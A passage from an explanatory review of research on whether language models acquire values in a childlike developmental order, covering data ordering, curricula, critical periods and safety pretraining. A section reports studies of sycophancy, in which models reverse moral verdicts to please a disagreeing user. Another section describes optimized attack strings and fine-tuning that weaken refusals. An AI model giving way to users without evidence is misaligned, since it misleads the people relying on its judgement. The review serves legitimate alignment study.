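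A larger test could settle whether models come to represent harm before fairness. By a rough calculation, reliably telling an accuracy of 75% from one of 87.5% would take about 150 test sentences per category. This would be feasible, because Reblitz-Richardson's full collection has 200 pairs per category. The checkpoints might also have to be closer together, because all the changes of interest happened within the first three. Honesty isn't one of the six categories, so researchers would have to write new pairs to test it.

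The companion paper also measures how similarly the model represents the six categories. Each probe defines a direction in the model's activation space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average cosine between categories was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. In the finished model, six non-moral distinctions, such as past versus present tense, averaged only 0.013.

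The moral categories therefore share something from early in training, although it may be emotional charge rather than morality. If the model built its idea of fairness on its idea of harm, we might expect those two directions to be especially close. The cosine between them is 0.26 in the layer that Reblitz-Richardson examined most closely, the same as the average for all pairs. This is weak evidence against dependence, since a model could learn one idea with the help of another and still store them separately.

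Reblitz-Richardson looked for a similar connection between simple norms and dilemmas. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. If the model represented this dilemma as a combination of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie mostly in the plane defined by the directions for those two categories. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two categories, compared with 4% for unrelated categories. The model's representation of a dilemma seems to draw on the simpler ideas, but they account for only a small part of it.

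### Whether models learn skills in a stable order

The test sets are too small to show whether models learn in a regular order that a developer could use to predict their values. Better evidence comes from research on skills unrelated to morality. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes the "implicit curriculum hypothesis" that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, with composite skills learned after their parts.

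They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, putting it in capitals or turning "run" into "running". They chained these into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy on each task passed a fixed threshold. The models came from four families and ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

The models learned the tasks in very similar orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order, and the lowest was 0.64. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to a word, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder or composite tasks. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, even though Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

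The order depends on how researchers define learning. When Liu and colleagues dated each skill by when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the models' orders agreed much less. The researchers suggest that a weak model can get close to its low best score very early without being able to do the task. Developmental psychologists face a similar choice when they decide how consistently a child must share before they say the child has learned to share.

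A composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. The 22 exceptions count against a strict rule that a model has to master the parts first.

Even the 54 cases don't establish that learning the composite depended on learning its parts. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors, it will get both right only about 72% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, the parts would count as having emerged and the composite would not, although the model may have been learning all of them at once. To show dependence, researchers would have to slow or speed up the learning of a part and see whether learning of the composite changed too, as in Ding's experiment on false belief and lying.

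None of these tasks is moral, but if moral skills develop the way skills at changing words do, the hypothesis predicts that models will usually be able to track both the facts and a speaker's beliefs before they can identify lies.

### Children and models on the same scale

Grammar allows a closer comparison, because researchers have measured the order in which both children and models learn it. In *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, from different random starting points. Every 100 training steps, they tested whether each copy gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. They compared the results of three of these tests with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged between 18 months and nearly 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then sentences with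 a clause inside, such as "The boy that I saw sang".

Of the 48 models, 46 passed the three tests in the children's order. If each model had followed a random order, about eight would have done so. But all 48 learned from the same text, so their agreement amounts to a single match with the children's order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

The models also seem to have passed the hardest test by a shortcut, since they tended to match the verb to the nearest noun and did no better than guessing when that noun was misleading. Evanson and colleagues add that frequency could explain the order as well as difficulty could, because simple sentences are also more common.

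The skills that the models learned last were already improving in the first few hundred steps. The models were learning all the skills at once, at different speeds. This conflicts with the strong reading of "stage", in which a later skill begins to develop only after an earlier one is complete. Differences in speed can produce a perfectly regular order even if no skill depends on another.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, tested whether the resemblance goes beyond such shared influences. They trained small models on transcripts from children's homes and on synthetic conversations with children, then asked whether the order in which the models learned words helped to predict the age at which children learn them. Their baseline prediction already used each word's frequency, its concreteness, and whether it was a noun, a verb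 or something else.

The models' order added nothing useful to these predictions. Feng and Frank used a standard score that falls as predictions become more accurate but rises when extra information is used to make them. A drop of more than 2 would have indicated a real improvement, but the score rose by 0.66. In a separate analysis of 20 children, models trained on a particular child's surroundings predicted which words that child said slightly better than other models did, but word frequency alone predicted them at least as well.

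So children and models may both learn common, concrete words early, and once we know which words those are, we learn nothing more about children from a model. The same could be true of norms. If models learned about harm first, the simplest explanation would be that words about harm are common, as Ramezani and colleagues found in talk with children. Developers could then predict the order by counting words, without studying children.

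Feng and Frank also show how much the input matters when there is little of it. They trained each model on 100,000 words from the home of one of 16 children. Each model predicted new speech from the home it was trained on better than speech from the other homes. A much simpler program that counts short sequences of words produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between the homes.

### What post-training changes

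Pretraining on ordinary text is apparently enough for a model to distinguish several moral concerns. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with the assistants developers had made from them. They used short scenarios to find a direction in the activations for each of five moral foundations, then checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They used social conventions as a baseline, following social domain theory's distinction between convention and morality.

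In all seven pretrained models, the posts for each of the five foundations were distinguishable from the baseline, though sometimes only slightly. Post-training then strengthened some distinctions and weakened others, depending on the developer. Care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, while all five foundations became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. If post-training merely completed a childhood-like development toward a single natural end point, we would expect the changes to be more similar across models.

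Yu and colleagues also pushed the models' activations along these directions while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily as expected. The distinctions can therefore affect a model's answers about its values, which a probe alone can't establish. But the questionnaire still measures judgement, and answering it requires no sacrifice.

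Huang and Cai (2026) studied something closer to conduct in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy means giving way to a user who offers an opinion or an objection but no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is one path from early pretraining to a released model. Each trial gave the model a short moral story, such as one about someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, sometimes "wrong" and sometimes "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

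The neutral remark was necessary because models often changed the verdict even without pressure. Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of the first phase of pretraining. Huang and Cai therefore measured how much more often a model changed the verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than after the neutral remark.

In most lineages, sycophancy was present before post-training, but it increased at different times. For Olmo 3 7B, the extra rate of reversals rose from 24 to 59 percentage points in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced text containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B was already sycophantic at its first available checkpoint. Apertus 8B showed little sycophancy until supervised fine-tuning, when its extra rate rose from 10 points to 27. Post-training as a whole typically raised or lowered the rate by about 11 points, depending on the lineage.

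Models become sycophantic at different points in training, whereas Liu and colleagues found that skills emerge in a steady order. The timing of sycophancy seems to depend on what each developer put into the training text and when, although Huang and Cai can't isolate the cause because other features of training changed too. A developer could reasonably expect a new model to learn to copy words before it learns to translate them, but could not expect it to become sycophantic at the same point as the last model.

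Post-training mostly determines which questions a model gives way on, as distinct from how often it gives way. Two assistants built on the same pretrained Llama-3.1 8B model reacted very differently when the user disagreed about the peanut story. The chance of a reversal rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant. For models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the checkpoint after DPO was a good guide to which questions the released model would give way on, while the pretrained model was a poor one. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept more of the pretrained model's pattern.

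The test is a limited measure of honesty because the model had not formed the first verdict itself, and half the time that verdict was the less defensible one, so changing it could be an improvement. But the results suggest that tests on pretraining checkpoints can miss much of what decides how a released assistant behaves under pressure.

### Kohlberg scores for finished models

Researchers have scored fully trained language models on Kohlberg's scale since at least 2023, and the models do suspiciously well. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz, and used other models to grade more than 600 answers. They placed 86% of the answers at Stage 5 or 6. The estimates they use for people put about half of responses at Stage 4 and only about a fifth higher. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged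 5.17.

These scores don't show that any model passed through Stages 1 to 4. Each model took the test once, after training, and a model that had gone through the stages in order could give the same answers as one that had never produced a Stage 2 argument. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but they aren't the smaller models after more training. Studies that compare younger children with a different group of older children have the same weakness.

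Kasat and colleagues doubt that the models developed. They propose that post-training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners, which they call "moral ventriloquism". This is plausible, since people who rate answers may well prefer lofty ones, as the adolescents in Rest's experiment did. But all 13 models had gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether the lofty language came from post-training or pretraining.

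They also report that the models reasoned at almost the same stage in every dilemma, whereas people's stage varies from one dilemma to another. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since answers that nearly always score 5 or 6 have little room to vary. They found that some models gave high-stage arguments but made choices that they consider typical of lower stages. This mismatch is harder to interpret, because people at different stages can make the same choice.

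Scoring the checkpoints of a single model would be a better test of whether it went through stages, but a pretraining checkpoint continues whatever text it receives. It may well produce a Stage 1 argument when given the opening of a frightened child's diary, and a Stage 5 argument when given the opening of a philosophy essay. Its score would depend on the prompt as much as on the model, so researchers would have to use the same varied set of prompts at every checkpoint and look for a change in the whole range of answers.

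## How the order of training data can change what a model learns

Checkpoints show the order in which a model learns from shuffled text, but the premise of lasting effect is about whether a model would end up different if it read the same text in a different order. Most experiments on this question have measured how well models predict text, judge grammar or classify images, so they are only indirect evidence about values. But a model learns values the way it learns everything else, through small adjustments to the same parameters, so anything that makes order matter for grammar could also make it matter for honesty.

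### Two steps in two orders

At each step of training, a program computes the loss, a number that rises as the model's predictions get worse. It also computes the gradient, g, which is the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The length of the move is g multiplied by the learning rate, η.

Suppose a model takes one step on text A and one on text B. If slopes were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference, because the two moves would add up to the same total. But the step on A takes the model to a new position, where B's loss has a different slope. How quickly a slope changes from place to place is called curvature, H. The step on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A, which changes the slope of B's loss by about −ηH_B g_A. The step on B therefore ends up η²H_B g_A away from where it would otherwise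 have gone. In the opposite order, the step on A shifts by η²H_A g_B. The gap between the two final positions is approximately:

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Both gradients in this formula are evaluated at the starting point. LeDoux (2026) derives the same extra term in *The Order Is The Message* and notes that it is standard in the mathematics of optimization.

For example, a model could have a single parameter, θ. A might be text that praises blunt answers, with a loss of ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. B might be text that praises tactful answers, with a loss of ½(θ−1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The gradients are θ and θ−1, and both curvatures are 1. The model starts at θ = 0.5, halfway between the two minima, with a learning rate of 0.5.

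| Order | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| B then A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The model trains on the same two texts in both cases, but the two orders leave it at points 0.25 apart, as the formula predicts: 0.5² × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. Each time, it finishes closer to the target of the text that came last, which is called the recency effect. The effect arises here because, when A comes first, the step on A moves the model from 0.5 to 0.75 away from B's target, which makes B's loss steeper and the step on B longer.

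Because the gap depends on η², a learning rate of 0.05 would shrink it to 0.0025. Real training involves a huge number of steps, however, and their effects can add up or cancel. Ten steps on A at this lower rate followed by ten on B take the model to about 0.58, and the reverse order takes it to about 0.42. If the same twenty steps alternate between A and B, the model ends at about 0.51 or 0.49, depending on which came first. Training on one subject at a time thus produces a gap about ten times as large as alternating does, which is why shuffling makes order matter so little.

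Mixing can also erase the effects of an earlier order. Suppose the two models at 0.625 and 0.375 both then train on an equal mixture of A and B at a rate of 0.5. Each step halves their distance from 0.5, and after five steps they are less than 0.01 apart. A developer who taught one value before another, then trained for a long time on text containing both, might find that the order had no lasting effect.

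This erasure is guaranteed only when the loss on the mixture has a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network has many valleys. If the loss on the mixed text had one valley at 0, another at 1 and a ridge between them at 0.5, the model at 0.625 would move to 1 and the model at 0.375 would move to 0. Further training on the same text would keep them apart. Whether an early difference lasts therefore depends on whether it puts the models in different valleys, and we can't tell that from the formula for two steps.

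LeDoux reports an extreme case in which order decided the outcome. A small network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. It trained on 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible ones. When the program showed these examples in the same order on every pass, the network got 99.5% of new pairs right after 487 passes with one order and 659 with another. When the program reshuffled the examples before each pass, the network got only 0.30% of new pairs right after 5,000 passes.

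However, one of the two successful orders was random. LeDoux's program picked it once and then repeated it, so the network didn't need a progression from easy to hard. It seems to have benefited from training on the same examples in the same sequence hundreds of times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once. Order also mattered much less in an easier version of the task that used 97 instead of 9,973 and made about a quarter of all pairs available for training. The reshuffled network learned that version too, and the networks with fixed orders learned it only about 20% faster, in a single run. LeDoux concludes that order matters most when the examples alone are barely enough to learn from.

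### How a falling learning rate changes the effect

Both steps in the example used the same learning rate, but developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training. If the first step has a rate of 0.5 and the second a rate of 0.05, training on A then B ends at about 0.29 and training on B then A at about 0.71, so the model finishes closer to the target of the first text. If the second rate is one third instead, both orders end at 0.5. A falling learning rate can therefore weaken, cancel or reverse the recency effect.

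The order of training data can affect language models in a similar way. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished models on the batches of text they had trained on, in the original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or one that fell to a tenth of its peak, fitted the last text they had seen far too closely. Models whose learning rate fell to zero did not, and they had the lowest loss on text from slightly before the end of training.

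*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) used the same kind of test to decide where to put the best data. The researchers retrained models with the same high-quality text inserted into a different tenth of training each time. The models did best when this text went into the part of training whose data a finished model had the lowest loss on. If the learning rate fell in sudden steps, that part could be well before the end of training.

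The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two learning rate schedules. One held the rate steady and lowered it only in the last 10% of training, while the other lowered it gradually along a curve. The developers tried each schedule with and without extra curated text in that last 10%. Adding the curated text to the steady schedule produced the best benchmark score of the four runs, 38.10, but adding it to the gradual schedule slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that the gradual schedule's rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new text, though they have not yet tested this. These results support the recommendation in the title of another recent paper, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026).

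Two laboratories could teach their models about harm, fairness and honesty in the same order and get opposite results because they lowered the learning rate differently. Teachers can't set a schedule like this for a child, so developers can't use evidence from childhood to choose a learning rate schedule.

A trained model also contains information about the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages on different material, then averaged its activations for the material from each stage. The six averages lay along a straight line, in the order of training. This doesn't show that the model gives more weight to what it learned last.

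### From "starting small" to curriculum learning

The idea that a network should learn like a child is older than large language models. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside them, so the network had to match a verb to a noun several words earlier. It failed when it was trained on the whole language at once, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and gradually included a larger share of complex ones. It also succeeded with the whole language at once if its memory was short at first and lengthened during training. Elman called this "the importance of starting small", and suggested that children's limited memory might help them to learn.

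In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried and failed to replicate the first famous result in favour of a childlike training order, published about six years earlier. Their networks learned at least as well when they were trained on the full language from the beginning. Starting with simple sentences could even be a disadvantage when the language was made more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. A network trained first on simple sentences may learn habits that it then has to unlearn.

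Interest revived in 2009, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published "Curriculum learning". They trained networks on regular shapes before irregular ones, and a language model on common words before adding rarer ones. Both did better than networks trained without a curriculum. Bengio's team suggested that easy examples might guide a network towards a better solution, which it would stay near when trained on harder examples. This is the most plausible way for the order of training data to have a lasting effect.

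Later results were less encouraging. LeDoux describes a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues, which ran thousands of experiments on ordering and found only marginal benefits from curricula when the data was clean and training was long. Wu's team attributed most of the benefit to the set of examples starting small and growing, a side effect of using a curriculum. LeDoux objects that they shuffled examples within each stage, so they never tested a fully fixed order. That is true, but a developer teaching values in the order children acquire them would probably shuffle within stages too.

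### Childlike and easy-to-hard orders in language models

A good curriculum could help a model learn faster, make it more capable at the end of training, or make what it has learned harder to remove. Most studies have looked for the first two.

The longest controlled comparison is Elgaar and Amiri's *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They gave every model the same 2,048-token passages, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the words' age of acquisition (based on ratings of when people learn each word), how common the words were, or how varied the verbs were. They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters, but only on the random order and the order by verb variety.

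The age-of-acquisition order did not consistently raise or lower scores on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. The other orders changed a few skills. Putting passages with less varied verbs first improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but the 410-million-parameter model didn't benefit. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points.

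Elgaar and Amiri's study comes closest to testing a childhood order in pretraining, but only loosely, because the words children learn first are different from the lessons they learn first. Sorting ordinary text by its words also doesn't reproduce the kind of language young children hear, since the passages with low scores tended to contain computer code, structured data and specialised vocabulary. Sorting changed when the model was trained on each source too, so, as Elgaar and Amiri point out, they can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from the effect of, say, more code early on. The result is evidence against a simple, low-effort version of the idea, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from text written for the purpose.

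Elgaar and Amiri also used a statistical model to divide training into five phases, based on 14 measurements of each checkpoint's parameters. The smallest models went through the same phases regardless of the order of their training text, and the order mainly affected how long they spent in each phase. If values developed in the same way, a curriculum modeled on childhood would change the pace of a model's development but not the stages it went through.

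The order of the training data affected how well small models held up in a long run. After 10 to 60 billion tokens, models trained in different orders looked much alike. By 300 billion, the loss of the small models trained in random order had begun to rise again, and their output layers showed signs of reaching the limits of their capacity. Small models trained in sorted orders mostly avoided this. Reversing the verb-based order removed much of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of sorting mattered too. But these differences largely disappeared at 410 million parameters, and today's assistants are far larger.

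Researchers have also tried ordering small training sets the way a child might encounter language. The BabyLM challenge invites teams to train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Teams have put short sentences before long ones, limited vocabulary before varied, and simple grammar before complex. None of these orders consistently improved performance. Orders based on the model itself, such as ranking examples by how much they influence its predictions, had substantial effects, but they may have little to do with how children learn. If an order helps because it fits a particular learner, an order copied from a different learner is unlikely to work as well.

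Reversing a curriculum is a good test of whether it works for the reason its designers think. In *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026) sorted Italian sentences by length or one of two measures of readability, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and compared the results with several random orders. GPT-2, which predicts the next word as current assistants do, was fairly stable when the easy sentences came first and changed more when the hard ones did. BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, was more sensitive to order in general. Some models seemed to get ahead early in training, but apparently because of which sentences they had seen so far, not because they were learning the language faster. The researchers conclude that order makes a model emphasise some properties of language over others but doesn't consistently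 make it better.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, compared easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training orders in post-training. They trained three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using five measures of difficulty, including how hard the problem was and how uncertain the model was about its answer. Which order worked better depended on how capable the model was and how complex the task was. "Easy before hard" seems most obviously right in mathematics, and the comparison with mathematics is what made model raising sound natural. If the rule is unreliable there, developers have little reason to assume that it holds for honesty. Experiments on curricula for safety preferences test more directly whether it holds for values.

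In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report clear gains from ordering training data. They sorted web pages by scores that developers had already computed to select good training text, such as a rating of how educational a page is. The table shows the average accuracy on eight benchmarks of models with 160 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens.

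| Order of the text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 37.09% |
| Highest-scoring tenth first | 37.10% |
| Lowest to highest throughout | 37.61% |
| Lowest to highest, twice, with half of the text each time | 38.19% |
| Lowest-scoring tenth first, highest-scoring tenth last | 38.28% |

Finishing with the best text helped, but starting with the best text alone had almost no effect. Ordering the text strictly from lowest to highest score also made the model forget. Its predictions of the lowest-scoring text improved quickly in the first third of training, then got worse once it was training only on high-scoring pages. Going through the range of scores more than once prevented this. When Dai and colleagues trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, combinations of these methods still beat random order by 0.4 to 3.5 points.

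Unlike the gains in Elgaar and Amiri's study, these didn't vanish in larger models, probably because Dai and colleagues sorted the text by quality and put the best last, which gave it the advantage of being recent. Their results support saving good material for the end and returning to old material along the way. For a developer teaching values, this would mean continuing to include simple lessons about harm after moving on to fairness, as parents do.

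### Critical periods in networks

So far, the text a model trained on last has had more influence on it. The first text would have more influence if the model had a critical period, a phase of learning in which an experience has effects that the same experience later cannot produce or undo. For instance, a child born with cataracts may never see normally if surgeons remove them too late. If models had critical periods for values, that would be a strong reason to teach values early.

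In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained image classifiers on images blurred to mimic a cataract, then on sharp images for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp images, and its error rate could be as much as three times as high. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage when they began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect later in training. The curves resembled those from experiments in which researchers had covered one of a kitten's eyes.

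Networks don't mature as brains do, so their critical periods must have another cause. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traced them to the number of layers and the structure of the data. Early experience can therefore have lasting effects without maturation, and a model could share at least this feature of childhood.

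But the effect depends on what kind of experience is missing. Turning the images upside down or scrambling their labels did no lasting harm, and the network recovered quickly once they returned to normal. Replacing the images with random noise was less harmful than blurring them. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that images have no fine detail.

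Training a model on simplified morality first could conceivably do lasting damage, as early training on blurred images can. A model that first reads thousands of texts in which lying is always wrong and every story has a villain might learn that morality has no fine detail. The effect could also be more like that of upside-down images, a high-level difference that later training easily corrects. Values seem closer to labels than to the edges and textures that blur removes, but the analogy is weak evidence either way, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with moral text.

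The damage from blur may also be easier to repair than it first seemed. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the original effect, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images arrived. This repaired almost all the damage, and all of it in a related experiment where the network began with only 1,000 images instead of blurred ones. Achille and colleagues had found critical periods even at a constant learning rate, and took this as evidence that a falling rate wasn't the cause. Pawlak's results suggest that a constant rate can also be too low for the network to undo its early learning. If a period ends because the learning rate is too low, it is critical only in a weak sense, since a developer can raise the rate.

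Language models don't seem to have a critical period for language. People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in small models. They trained some models on German or Finnish for six epochs and then on English for six, and others on the two languages in alternation from the beginning, with 600 million tokens per language.

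The models that started English late learned it as well as those that read both languages from the start, or slightly better. When English came first, the models forgot almost all of it while learning the second language. Neither result matches the human pattern. Extending training to 48 epochs per language didn't prevent the models from forgetting the first language, but continuing to include some of it alongside the second did.

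Constantinescu and colleagues artificially produced a critical period. After training models on a first language, they penalized changes to the parameters that mattered most to it. The models then kept much of their first language and learned the second less well, as adults do. A developer could in principle use such a penalty to protect early values, but it would also make later learning harder, including correcting those values.

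The blurred-image and language studies disagree less than they appear to. Constantinescu and colleagues started training on the second language with a new optimizer, the part of the training program that sets how far each parameter moves. If this also restarted the learning rate, it would have helped the models adapt, as Pawlak's reset did. The early training also differed, because a model trained on blurred images learns something false about sharp ones, whereas German is reasonable preparation for English.

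Forgetting is the more immediate concern for anyone who wants to teach a model values early in training, as children learn them early in life. A person who learned at 3 not to hit usually keeps that norm even after a few years without hearing about it, but a model trained on text about harm only at the beginning might lose what it learned.

### What survives later training

Teaching a model something early can still have an advantage if the model keeps training on it. Developers often fine-tune a general model on specialised text, and Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, asked whether developers should include some of that text in pretraining too. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text, either alone or with a small share of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each specialised dataset had about 300 million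 tokens. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the same specialised data until further training stopped helping.

Early exposure lowered the loss in all three subjects, although the reductions were small: 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. But a model with early exposure needed only about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match the music score that a standard model reached after 200 billion. It also forgot less of its general knowledge during fine-tuning. Mixing general text into the standard model's fine-tuning helped, but the model with early exposure still did better.

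Some of this advantage may come from training on the specialised text more times. When music made up 5% of pretraining, the model trained on the whole music dataset about 33 times before fine-tuning. The standard model couldn't have caught up by repeating the dataset more during fine-tuning, because it would have started to memorise the examples. Mixing them into general text allowed many more useful repetitions. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of spreading the examples out as well as any benefit of starting early.

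Small datasets produced a different result. Introducing 30 million tokens of music in the last 20 billion tokens of a long pretraining run worked better than repeating them from the start. With 3 million tokens, even introducing them late caused too much memorisation. A developer who has only a few million tokens of carefully written text about honesty could therefore do harm by repeating it throughout pretraining, unless they can rewrite it in many ways.

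In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested how well models retain what they have learned when they are later trained on something else. They pretrained models on web text, post-trained them on music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included some or all of the music data. All the models predicted music about equally well right after post-training, but those with more early exposure to music forgot less of it after the chemistry training. The pattern was similar with other combinations of music, chemistry and instruction-following, and in models with 1 billion parameters as well as 135 million.

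They also kept the amount of music training equal by giving every model each piece exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Saving all the music for post-training gave the best performance immediately afterwards. Moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at the end of post-training but better after the chemistry training. This is the clearest evidence here that timing itself has a lasting effect. A developer who tests a model only at the end of post-training could therefore pick the recipe with less durable results.

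In both studies, early exposure meant scattering examples throughout pretraining. The results support starting early and continuing, but they aren't evidence about whether one kind of lesson should come before another.

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a mathematical model of a simple two-layer network. Some of the network's features, the patterns it can detect, are useful only for music, and others are shared between subjects. If the pretraining data contains no music, the network doesn't develop the music features, so post-training has to adapt the shared ones to music. Training on chemistry then changes the shared features again, which undoes that adaptation. If the pretraining data contains even a little music, the network can develop separate features for it, and these remain because training on chemistry doesn't change them.

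This explanation may fit values less well than it fits music. Chemistry text rarely involves musical notation, but a model can be honest or dishonest in almost any task, so later training is likely to affect whatever features honesty depends on. If that training rewards flattery, an early start may offer much less protection than it did for music. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned their models with ordinary text prediction and did not test whether early lessons survive reinforcement learning. Experiments on the timing of safety data come closer to testing this.

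## Teaching values early or late in training

Supporters of model raising expect values to last longer if a model learns them from the start. Two research groups have tested this by pretraining similar models and varying when safety lessons or moral commentary first appeared, which is a more direct test than the experiments on music and chemistry.

### Delaying safety lessons

For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They took their safety material from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which reports that such material cut the success rate of attacks on standard safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4%. Some of it was harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to keep the facts but explain the danger. The most harmful pages became conversations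 in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. Harmful text also contained a special marker at random points, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

One model trained on the safety material from the beginning, one started after 20% of pretraining, one started after 60%, and a fourth did not train on it at all. Before the safety material began, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Sam and colleagues compare this to how people often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies.

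The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after standard post-training that included some refusals, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The mathematics was unrelated to safety, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In a separate test, a program searched for a string of characters that would make each model more likely to comply with a harmful request.

The researchers generated answers in two ways. In ordinary decoding, the program picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. In safety-aware decoding, it develops ten candidate answers at once and drops the half in which the harm marker is most likely to come next. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

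| Test | Ordinary decoding | Safety-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Against an optimized string of characters | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

In the abstract of the paper's first version, from January 2026, Sam and colleagues concluded that starting earlier generally makes models more robust. The fuller results don't support such a simple rule, and in their discussion they say the best timing depends on the setting. They suggest that a model may need a basic understanding of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow rules from safety lessons. But safety-aware decoding relies on the model's association between the marker and harm, which may benefit from as much practice as possible. They didn't test either explanation.

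They also trained linear probes to tell safe text from harmful text. The probes did best on models that had started earliest, especially when the training text included the markers. But with ordinary decoding, these models were usually not the safest. A model can apparently get better at recognizing harm without getting better at refusing to help with it, just as preschoolers say they should share stickers equally but keep most for themselves.

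An earlier start also meant more safety material. The model that started at 0% of training was trained on two and a half times as many tokens from the mixture containing that material as the model that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety material didn't consistently produce a safer model. So more isn't always better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of timing. The delay also gave the model a first phase without harmful content, which may itself have helped. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers have to use the same safety material at different points in training.

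### Moral commentary from the first token

Minder and colleagues' experiment on Synthetic Persona Pretraining was the first large test of the model-raising proposal. They had a language model write moral reflections on about 10% of the documents in the training text. The reflections were in the first person, averaged 53 tokens, and judged the preceding text of the document against a written constitution. About half of the annotated text was harmful and the rest was a random sample of harmless text, so that the model being trained wouldn't associate moral reflection only with harmful subjects. The reflections made the training text only about 0.55% longer.

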